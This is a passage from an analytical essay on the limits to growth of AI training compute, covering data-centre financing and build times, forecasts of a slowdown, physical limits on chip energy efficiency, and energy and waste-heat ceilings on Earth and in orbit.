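So far lenders have been willing to cover the difference. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan in November 2025. About $34.5 billion pays for chips that Google designed and Broadcom supplies, and the remaining $15.2 billion or so pays for five data centres. Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75 percent interest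 on most of that protected debt, and 8.5 percent on the other $4.5 billion, which has no protection and is repaid last.

Financing therefore doesn't look like the immediate limit. But the lenders are relying on revenue that Anthropic has yet to earn, and on guarantees from companies that profit from the sale. The bet has gone well so far, with Anthropic's annualised revenue passing $47 billion by May 2026. Epoch AI says it would be natural to expect such growth to slow as companies like Anthropic approach the size of the world's largest firms.

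The plans for the rest of the decade are larger still:

- OpenAI expects its data centres to draw at least 10 GW in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.
- Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 GW for AI developers through 2028. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, so this could cost about $1 trillion.
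- The consulting firm McKinsey projects that demand for data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030, which The Information puts at almost $7 trillion.

Even the McKinsey projection implies a slowdown. The largest companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. If all AI spending grew that fast from $1 trillion in 2026, it would total nearly $19 trillion from 2026 to 2030. A total of $7 trillion over those five years would mean growth of about 17 percent a year.

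### How much of the money reaches one run

The final training run takes a small part of a developer's compute budget. At OpenAI it took about a tenth of research compute in 2024, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was not unusual. Final runs took 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had just published their accounts. The rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that the companies never released. The final run's share of FLOP is probably higher than its share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

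AI companies also spend part of their compute budgets on serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models. If Anthropic's final training runs took the same share of research compute as OpenAI's, they accounted for about 6 percent of its total compute spending.

A developer can make its largest training run grow faster than its budget for a while by giving that run a bigger share of its research compute. But raising the share from 10 to 100 percent would give a one-time tenfold gain, equal to about 17 months of fivefold annual growth, and would leave no compute for experiments.

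The leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows a third faster than the world's, as OpenAI's recently did, a 20 percent share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. Epoch AI calculates that after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year for their compute to keep growing fourfold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or around 6 percent of world output.

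If spending stopped rising instead, the stock of chips would still grow for a time. Suppose purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year and chips last three years. The stock then equals about 1.6 times the latest year's purchases. After two more years of purchases at that level, it would equal three times a year's purchases, nearly double what it was, even if chips got no better.

### Why bigger machines take longer to build

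Bigger machines also take longer to build. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that this would slow growth even if the money were available. It compared lead times (the time from planning a project to using the result) at different levels of spending.

| What a developer has to do | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
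| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to construction time. Investors don't know how much AI will earn, so they would rather spend in steps and see the returns from each before paying for the next. If a step takes longer to build, they wait longer to learn whether it paid off. Few would pay for a thousandfold increase at once. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre alone needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and when Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

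OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to around 2035.

Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, but the delay reaches about five years because it accumulates over a little more than five steps of 2.2-fold each. If every tenfold increase adds a year of waiting, the first step takes about four months longer than it otherwise would and the fifth about 20 months longer.

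The result depends on how much delay each tenfold increase adds. Epoch AI said it might be as little as four months, and by the same calculation that would delay the cluster by less than two years. Companies can also build faster than the table suggests. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money.

Events since then suggest that the estimate was too pessimistic for the next few years. OpenAI tripled its spending on compute in 2026 instead of slowing down. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that Meta's Hyperion site was due in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to be running at large scale by January 2028. Anthropic's lenders committed money for data centres before construction began, although they release the money for the chips in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Anthropic also spread the work over several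 developers, who could build at the same time.

The argument is stronger for chip factories. A new one takes four or five years to build, and a trillion-dollar cluster would need several times the spending that Epoch AI expected existing factories could support.

### Nesov's forecast of a slowdown until 2050

Nesov estimated how long a slowdown might last if spending stopped growing, starting with the growth of the machines used for pre-training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The leading machines of 2024 had 100,000 H100s and ran at 10^20 FLOP/s, and he expected the Abilene machine to reach 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 2026. That would be about 160-fold growth in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

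On the same trend, a machine in 2028 would run at 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s and cost $140 billion, which Nesov considered "borderline plausible". It could train a model using about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in three and a half months. A 2030 machine would cost $770 billion, and he doubted anyone would pay for it unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

If spending stays at $140 billion, only price-performance can improve, and he took that to be 1.4-fold a year. From 2022 to 2028 the speed of the largest machine would have grown about 2,000-fold. Doing that again at the slower rate takes:

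log(2,000) / log(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years

That puts the second 2,000-fold increase around 2050. He thought it would also help pre-training less than the first, since developers would have run out of new text. By his estimate, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens to train a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its parameters at a time. That is nearly three times as many tokens as the indexed web contains.

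Readers of *Slowdown After 2028* questioned its assumption of level spending. One guessed from the supply side that chip production would grow 1.3-fold a year and chips would improve 1.2-fold, for combined growth of about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov then used the dot-com bubble as a comparison. The largest projects around 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. Nesov let AI spending grow by a similar factor after 2028, or about 1.1-fold a year, and also got 1.55-fold growth. Both agreed that this would bring the date forward to about 2045.

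Another reader pointed out that Nvidia's large profit margins would probably shrink. Nesov replied that this could cut the cost of a machine by 60 percent at most, which would save less than three years. If margins shrank before 2030, growth would be faster this decade and the slowdown afterwards would look even sharper.

A more serious objection was that growth could slow even more. Chips improve because chipmakers spend heavily on research, which they fund with chip sales. If spending on chips levels off, research budgets may too, and price-performance could improve more slowly than 1.4-fold a year. Nesov agreed that this would deepen the slowdown, but didn't think the link between spending and progress had been strong enough in the past to base a forecast on it.

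His dates also assume that AI does not transform the economy by 2045 or 2050, which he did not particularly expect. Even on that assumption, he doubted growth would be smooth and pictured a crash in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level.

His forecast for 2026 was slightly too low. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, or 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about a third more than he expected from Abilene. But his 2028 machine needs the equivalent of 15 million H100s, four times what Epoch AI expects at Hyperion in January 2028. A developer would probably have to combine several sites to stay on the trend.

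### What 1 percent of world output would buy

Suppose the world spent 1 percent of its 2030 output, or about $1.4 trillion, on a single machine for training AI, and later replaced it for the same amount in constant dollars. This assumption is very generous, because the nearly $1 trillion spent in 2026 covers every company's chips and buildings.

The budget is ten times the cost of Nesov's 2028 machine. If that machine can do a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP and price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, the largest run in year Y is:

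10 × 5 × 10^28 × 1.4^(Y − 2028) FLOP

For comparison, the last column assumes that price-performance improves only 1.2-fold a year after 2030.

| Year | Run at 1.4-fold a year (FLOP) | Run at 1.2-fold a year after 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10^30 | 10^30 |
| 2040 | 3 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^30 |
| 2060 | 2 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^32 |

The 2030 run would be about five times Epoch AI's forecast for that year. If runs then kept growing fivefold a year, the 2040 run would take 10^37 FLOP, more than 300,000 times the figure in the table.

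The effect of changing some assumptions is easy to calculate. Runs of nine months instead of three and a half would multiply every figure by 2.6. If the budget rose with world output at 3 percent a year, the run would be 1.3 times as large in 2040 and 2.4 times as large in 2060. If the largest run got only a tenth of the money, every figure would fall tenfold, equivalent to a delay of about seven years at growth of 1.4-fold a year. The rate of chip improvement matters more than any of these over 30 years, since the two columns differ by a factor of 100 in 2060.

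## How far computer chips can still improve

A training run of 2 × 10^34 FLOP in 2060, on a budget of 1 percent of world output, requires the computing power that a dollar buys to keep growing 40 percent a year for more than 30 years. Recent growth has been slightly faster. Epoch AI divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and found growth of about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys 37 times as much computing power, which is also growth of 49 percent a year.

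Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A trend fitted to three years therefore depends a lot on when one generation of chips went on sale.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the H100 at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic. The B200's rating works out to about 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule.

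### What has made chips faster

In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes the gains to more transistors, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. Comparing two chips lets us roughly separate these causes. The P100 has 15 billion transistors, and the H100, from 2022, has 80 billion and a clock about 1.2 times as fast. Those two changes alone would make the H100 about 6.5 times as fast, but in 16-bit arithmetic it is 47 times as fast. Most of the remaining factor of seven comes from tensor cores, circuits that do little except multiply grids of numbers, which is the main work in a neural network.

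Further specialisation could probably improve chips by about a factor of ten. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, that third uses about ten times as many transistors as the multiplication requires. Removing the extra transistors would make the chip less flexible.

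Shorter numbers helped too. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy of a multiplication about 16-fold. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, so developers can't shorten numbers much further.

Moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so a 16-bit number takes 80, around 500 times the energy of the calculation that uses it. Stacking memory chips beside the processor shortens the distance the data travels. Designers also keep data on the processor itself, but the memory cells there have almost stopped shrinking. According to Lammers, TSMC's 2-nanometre generation fits 38.1 megabits into a square millimetre, compared with 32 for its 5-nanometre generation, a gain of 19 percent over two generations.

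### The roadmap for smaller transistors

Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops chip technology with the large manufacturers, published a new roadmap in 2026. For each generation, Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates and the height of a standard cell, the building block engineers assemble chips from. Multiplying the two gives a measure of the area a piece of logic takes up.

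| Generation | Expected year | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Product (nm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 | 132 | 6,336 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 |

The area shrinks 3.2-fold in about 12 years, so density grows about 10 percent a year, compared with 41 percent at the pace of Moore's law. The gate spacing stays at 42 nanometres for about five years, and most of the later gain comes from stacking one of the two types of transistor on top of the other. The problem is partly silicon itself, because the current drops sharply when the channel that carries it through a transistor gets thinner than about 10 nanometres. For this reason, imec is studying materials that form sheets a single layer thick.

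Denser chips are also harder to cool, because the energy each transistor uses is falling more slowly than its size. *More Moore* (2020), a roadmap from the engineering society IEEE, projected that this energy would fall by only about 11 percent per generation, less than a halving in total between 2020 and 2034. A later edition allowed for up to 14.6 times as much computing per unit of chip area by 2037, but only a twofold gain in efficiency. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, point out that a chip using all of that capacity would give off about 5,600 watts in the space of one that now gives off 700. To stay at 700 watts, its clock would have to run about seven times slower.

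Each generation of chips also costs more to make. The newest lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, cost around $380 million each, roughly twice as much as the previous kind. In March 2025 TSMC put the cost of six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona at $165 billion. The target in the IEEE roadmap was for a chip with the same function to become 15 percent cheaper every two or three years, or 6 to 8 percent a year. Even if the industry meets that target, most of a 49 percent yearly gain has to come from design and chip sellers charging less.

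Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in scaling, power and cost "have slowed to a crawl". People have announced the end of chip progress too early before, as Moravec recalled of the 1970s, but this time the manufacturers' own research partner is forecasting the slowdown.

### The estimate of another factor of 200

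Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how efficient conventional chips could become. They looked at CMOS, the type of silicon circuit in nearly all computers, and at 4-bit arithmetic, because they wanted an upper limit. Almost all the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × V² × N

Q is the energy to switch one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch for each operation. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, or how much charge it takes to raise its voltage. L is the length of wire per transistor, and V is the supply voltage. They estimated a range for each:

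- Q runs from 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules. The Landauer limit sets the smallest energy that could store a bit, and a transistor needs 10 to 100 times more to hold it reliably.
- N runs from 30 to 3,000. A good 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and in a typical circuit about a tenth of them switch on each cycle. The top of the range allows for control circuits.
- C is about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre today and barely changed between 2007 and 2022. The low end allows a tenfold improvement.
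- L runs from 12.5 to 190 nanometres, depending on how far transistors shrink.
- V runs from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 now.

Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, switching costs 1.7 × 10^-19 × 300, or about 5 × 10^-17 joules. The wires cost:

6.3 × 10^-11 × 4.9 × 10^-8 × 0.06 × 300 ≈ 5.5 × 10^-17 joules

The total is about 10^-16 joules per FLOP, or a little under 10^16 FLOP per joule. Ho and his colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges many times and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. This is lower because one of the two energies is often far above its middle value and makes up most of the total.

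For 16-bit arithmetic, the limit is a sixteenth of that, about 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency improves 40 percent a year, chips would reach this limit about 16 years after the H100, in the late 2030s. The limit is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

This limit would matter for large training runs even if the chips were free. On chips at the 16-bit limit, a run of 2 × 10^34 FLOP would use 7 × 10^19 joules. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $1.9 trillion, more than the projected cost of the whole machine. If 4-bit arithmetic were good enough for training, the electricity would cost around $120 billion. So the faster of the two growth rates to 2060 probably requires very low precision, much cheaper electricity or a different kind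 of chip.

### Later and lower estimates

At a conference in October 2023, Frank and Edwards said they thought conventional transistors had much less room to improve. They expected about a twofold gain from the industry roadmap and perhaps another fourfold gain before random thermal motion made circuits unreliable.

The disagreement is mostly about wires and voltage. In a working circuit, a signal has to charge the wiring, the unwanted capacitance of nearby parts and the inputs of several other transistors. Frank and Edwards estimated this overhead at 30 to 40 times the energy of the transistor gate alone. They projected that a typical signal would use about 2 × 10^-16 joules around 2030. The middle values in the calculation above imply about 4 × 10^-19 joules for a transistor and its wire, about 500 times less. Reaching that level would require wires several times shorter and a voltage about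 a third of today's, which no published roadmap includes.

Frank and Edwards's eightfold gain includes only improvements in devices. They also compared the supercomputers ASCI Red and Frontier and found that efficiency rose 41,570-fold between 1997 and 2022. Better devices account for a factor of about 200 and better design for about 208. If designers can still remove the H100's tenfold overhead, the combined gain would be about 80-fold, which is within Ho's range. I expect the total to be in the lower half of that range, because both roadmaps show energy per switch falling slowly.

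Two works from 2026 also suggest a tighter limit. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts the minimum energy for CMOS at about 100 femtojoules (0.1 picojoules) per operation, or 10^13 FLOP per joule, only seven times better than the H100. It cites Ho and colleagues for this figure, although their 16-bit limit is about 3.4 femtojoules. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* treats 1 to 100 femtojoules as the range for new devices beyond digital CMOS. On that view, most of the 200-fold improvement would need hardware that Ho's estimate was meant to exclude.

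*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses the higher figure, 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, as its central limit. Its low case is 1.6 × 10^14, which is the same sevenfold gain for 16-bit arithmetic.

### The Landauer limit for AI arithmetic

Chips that did not work like today's could in principle come much closer to the Landauer limit. Forethought rounds the minimum of 8 bit erasures per 8-bit operation up to 10, to allow for intermediate steps:

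3 × 10^20 erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule

Forethought assumes that today's chips perform 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. Its starting figure is higher than the H100's roughly 3 × 10^12 in 8-bit arithmetic and the sustained efficiency of about 10^12 that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives for 2026. Starting from the H100's efficiency, the gap is seven orders of magnitude, which would take 45 to 50 years to close if efficiency improves by 40 percent a year.

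| Limit | Arithmetic | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| B200 | 16-bit | 2.1 × 10^12 |
| Ho and colleagues' limit for CMOS | 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| Ho and colleagues' limit for CMOS | 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 |
| Landauer limit, known multiplier designs | 8-bit | 7 × 10^17 |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation | 8-bit | 3 × 10^19 |

The second-to-last row uses the 512 erasures of known multiplier circuits. Real chips are further from the limit for several reasons.

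One obstacle is noise. Heat makes electrons move at random, which can flip a bit. The chance of a flip is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At the Landauer limit, E is kT ln 2 and the chance is one half, so the bit is useless. A chip with 10^11 transistors running at 10^9 cycles a second has about 10^20 chances of an error every second. The chip would make around ten million errors a second with E at 30 kT, and about one every two weeks with E at 60 kT. *Predictive first-principles simulations* gives about 100 kT per switch as the practical floor for reliable logic, 144 times the Landauer limit. It adds that neural networks can tolerate some errors and might run below that floor.

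Wires use even more energy. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, 200 million times the energy of erasing it at the Landauer limit. This energy depends on the wire's length and voltage, not on how much information the chip erases. Lowering the voltage helps because the energy falls with the square of the voltage, but a transistor at room temperature needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. Theorists have calculated that transistors could still switch at 36 millivolts, but the "on" and "off" currents would then differ by only a factor of four.

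The other drawback is lost speed, because the experiments with the glass bead reached the Landauer limit only when the erasure was slow. A slower chip does less work in its lifetime, so the owner has to buy more chips. It also wastes more energy on each calculation, because transistors leak a little current all the time.

### Reversible chips

Reversible chips try to recover the energy in a signal instead of turning it into heat. An ordinary circuit connects a wire abruptly to the power supply and loses ½CV² each time, where C is now the capacitance of the whole wire. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, the loss is about:

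(RC/t) × CV²

R is the resistance in the path. Making the ramp ten times longer cuts the loss tenfold, until leakage becomes the main loss. A resonator, which works like a pendulum, stores the returning energy and uses it for the next step. The logic also has to be reversible, so that the circuit erases no information.

Frank and Edwards calculated that a reversible design could do 100 times as much switching per joule as the best conventional CMOS at the end of the roadmap, or about 400 times as much as conventional CMOS at the same voltage. These preliminary results left out the extra circuits that reversible designs need. They also applied to chips using about a hundredth of a watt each, while an H100 uses 700 watts. To do the same work, a company would need far more chips, or many stacked layers of them.

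That is a poor trade at current prices. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and five years of its electricity at about $3,000. Halving the power would save about 5 percent of the total, while halving the speed would nearly double the cost of each calculation. Reversible chips make more sense for a company that can't get a larger power connection, or once chips are much cheaper.

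The London startup Vaire Computing has gone furthest in building reversible chips. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company claimed its components could halve the electricity that many computations use, but nobody outside the company had verified this. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* reports a saving of about 30 percent for Vaire's test chip, Ice River, and expresses doubt that this will persuade the large data-centre companies. A founder told eeNews Europe that the chip's logic consisted of simple adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a line. Physics World's *Reversible computing could help solve AI's looming energy crisis* reports that the company was still working on prototypes in 2026. These reports don't show how much electricity the chips would save when running an AI model.

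### Analog, optical and quantum computers

Analog chips do arithmetic with electric currents. A memory cell stores a parameter as a conductance, the circuit applies an input as a voltage, and the current through the cell is the product of the two. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The parameters stay in memory, so the chip avoids moving them, the step that uses the most energy in a digital chip. But the results are noisy, and converting them back to digital form takes energy. In 2023 IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million parameters on five such chips, almost as accurately as the digital version. They reported up to 12.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, about four times the H100's 8-bit figure. This is evidence from an actual AI task, but leading language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

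Optical chips multiply numbers by passing light through components that dim or combine it. In 2023 a team at Cornell estimated that optical hardware could eventually run that year's largest language models on a hundredth of the energy. But when the company Lightmatter ran standard image and language models on an optical processor in 2025, it performed 65.5 × 10^12 operations a second on about 80 watts, or 8 × 10^11 operations per joule, which is a little worse than the H100. Light is already better than copper at carrying data over longer distances, and imec's roadmap includes optical connections in future chips. These would reduce the energy used to move data but not the energy used for arithmetic.

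Thermodynamic computing uses the random motion that ordinary chips have to suppress. In March 2026 the British research agency ARIA presented CN101, a thermodynamic chip from Normal Computing. Its intended uses include drawing random samples, which some AI methods need in large numbers. The chip is too new for anyone to know how much it helps.

Quantum computers are the least likely to help with training. Their advantages are largest on problems with small inputs and an enormous number of possibilities, such as simulating molecules. Training a language model, however, means reading trillions of tokens and adjusting trillions of parameters, and loading that much data into a quantum computer could use up any time it saved. Quantum computers can also perform far fewer operations than ordinary chips. IBM plans to finish one in 2029 that can perform 100 million operations on 200 error-corrected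 quantum bits, while a single H100 does 100 million multiplications in about a tenth of a microsecond.

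## How large computers could become over centuries

Once chips reach their best possible efficiency, the only way to get more computing is to run more of them. That takes more energy, and nearly all of it becomes heat. Over centuries, the size of the largest computers therefore depends on how much power people can collect and how much heat they can get rid of.

### Energy ceilings on Earth and around the sun

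Forethought estimated an energy ceiling in the same 2025 note that asked how far software could go. Data centres used 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and AI took 10 to 20 percent of that, so AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent. If this share rose 100-fold, AI would use 10 to 30 percent. Solar power on Earth could also raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these give:

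100 × 3,000 = 300,000

Forethought puts this at about five orders of magnitude. Most sunlight misses the Earth, so collecting all of it in space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

The factor of 3,000 is optimistic. People use about 20 terawatts (TW) of power, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Three thousand times that is 120 watts per square metre, about two-thirds of the sunlight that reaches the ground. Ordinary solar panels convert only 20 to 25 percent of the sunlight that hits them. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts by the physicist Damon Binder, estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would produce about 6,000 TW, or roughly 300 times present energy use. Using 300 instead of 3,000 would lower Forethought's ceiling by one order of magnitude.

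Forethought then adds its ceilings for software and chips, which come from comparisons with human learning and from the Landauer limit.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | 12 |
| Better chips | 6 |
| More energy on Earth | 5 |
| **Total using energy on Earth** | **23** |
| The rest of the sun's output | 9 |
| **Total using the whole sun** | **32** |

Adding orders of magnitude multiplies the gains, so the totals hold only if people reach every ceiling. Chips would have to work close to the Landauer limit. With today's kind of circuit, Forethought's chip ceiling would be two instead of six orders of magnitude, and the total on Earth would be 19. The software figure is partly a guess. Forethought also leaves out regulation, falling returns on investment and every other human obstacle. Its totals cover all the world's AI computing, and any single training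 run would get only part of that.

Without the software gain, the ceiling for computing on Earth is 11 orders of magnitude above the level of early 2025. AI chips then drew roughly 3 to 10 gigawatts (GW) and, at Forethought's figure of 10^13 FLOP per joule, supplied 3 × 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP/s. A year of computing at that ceiling would total between 10^41 and 3 × 10^41 FLOP, at least as much as Cotra's estimate for the whole evolution of animal brains. With today's kind of circuit, the year's total would be about 10^37 FLOP.

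*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives a lower ceiling for computing on Earth, 10^40 FLOP a year. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match the brain, that would still be enough to run about 10^17 simulated workers.

### From ceilings to dates

Once chips stop improving and AI's share of the energy supply levels off, computing can grow only as fast as energy use. The earlier formula for the time to close a shortfall also gives the time energy use takes to reach each ceiling.

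| Yearly growth in energy use | Years for a 3,000-fold rise | Years for a further billionfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 800 | 2,080 |
| 2 percent | 400 | 1,050 |
| 3 percent | 270 | 700 |
| 15 percent | 57 | 148 |
| 100 percent (doubling every year) | 12 | 30 |

Two percent is close to the 2.14 percent a year at which world energy use grew between 1964 and 2024, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). Growth since 1800 has been slower. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives about 6,000 terawatt-hours for 1800 and 180,000 for 2022, which works out to 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, the 3,000-fold rise would take more than 500 years.

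Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego, made a similar calculation with power use growing tenfold a century, or 2.3 percent a year. After 400 years, people would use as much power as all the sunlight reaching Earth provides, and after 1,300 years, as much as the whole sun gives off, according to UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*. Murphy meant to show that such growth has to stop, and said the calculation was not a prediction.

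If the Earth can supply only 300 times today's energy, growth of 2 percent a year reaches that limit in about 290 years instead of 400. AI might change the growth rate, which could move these dates much further. Nachtrieb and Smith assumed growth of 15 percent a year, the recent rate for data centres' electricity use, and found that in about 60 years demand would match all the sunlight reaching Earth. But they counted all data-centre power as AI, and they extended a five-year trend for decades. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if energy production moved into space.

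### If robots build the factories

Energy use could grow much faster if robots made the power plants and also made more robots. Growth would then be limited by how quickly a power system can produce as much energy as it took to build. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. It would take ten days to produce enough energy to make another panel, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than they can supply the energy to make new ones.

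Binder applied this reasoning to the whole American economy, using official data on what each industry buys from the others. He assumed that robots and computers replaced human workers but production methods stayed the same. At its fastest possible growth, the economy would double in about seven months. If it ran on today's solar panels instead of fossil fuels, doubling would take about 17 months, because the panels and the equipment around them need about 1.6 years to pay for themselves. At that pace, a 3,000-fold rise in energy use would take about 17 years.

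Binder also designed a lighter solar system, meant to last one year instead of 25. Most of the material in today's panels is there to help them survive decades outdoors, which a rapidly growing economy doesn't need. The lighter system could double every ten days to a month, even after allowing for factories and transport. Its panels need materials not yet in large-scale production, and known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 TW, about five times present energy use. Seawater could supply iodine, and he thinks a design without caesium should be possible.

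Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. It forecasts that AI will first direct human workers and then run robot factories, which could copy themselves about once a year with present technology. According to the paper, physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks with tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Binder's calculation shows what materials and energy would allow if robots did all the work, not whether anyone will build such robots or whether people would let them cover the land with panels.

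Using robot factories to argue that a shortage of compute won't prevent advanced AI has a more basic problem, which is that an economy without human workers already needs machines that can do nearly everything people do. If the shortage stops people from building those machines, the factories never appear, and energy use keeps growing at about 2 percent a year. The faster growth rates matter mainly for how large computers could become after advanced AI exists.

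### Heat at the Earth's surface

Computers turn the electricity they use into heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so the surface warms until the outgoing heat balances the incoming heat. Today this effect is tiny. Balbi and Lingam calculate that the heat from human energy use is 0.04 watts per square metre, while greenhouse gases from human activity trap 2.7.

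They estimate the warming, ΔT, from this formula:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1

T₀ is the Earth's present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin. Q is the added heat in watts per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 30 percent. The table applies the formula to energy from nuclear power, which adds heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel.

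| Energy use compared with today | Warming from the heat alone | Years away at 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.2 °C | 230 |
| 500 times | 6 °C | 310 |
| 3,000 times | 31 °C | 400 |
| 10,000 times | 80 °C | 465 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of about 6 °C might make most ecosystems collapse. So people could not use 3,000 times as much nuclear energy on the ground and keep the planet livable, however much fuel they had. The formula is rough. It leaves out effects of the warming itself, such as more water vapour in the air, which would probably add to the warming.

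Solar power heats the planet less, because panels add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the Earth would have reflected. Even perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add heat equal to 30 percent of the energy they collect. Real panels waste most of the light they absorb, so they add more heat for each unit of electricity. Balbi and Lingam conclude that, with either kind of energy, growth in energy use of about 1 percent a year would make a planet like ours uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

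This limit applies to energy use, not to the amount of computing done with that energy. Chips that recovered their energy, which is the goal of reversible designs, could do more computing while producing the same heat.

### Computing in orbit

A computer in orbit can radiate its heat into space, and a solar panel in a well-chosen orbit is in sunlight almost all the time. Google said in November 2025 that such a panel could produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. Orbital data centres would also avoid the wait for grid connections, which limits projects on Earth.

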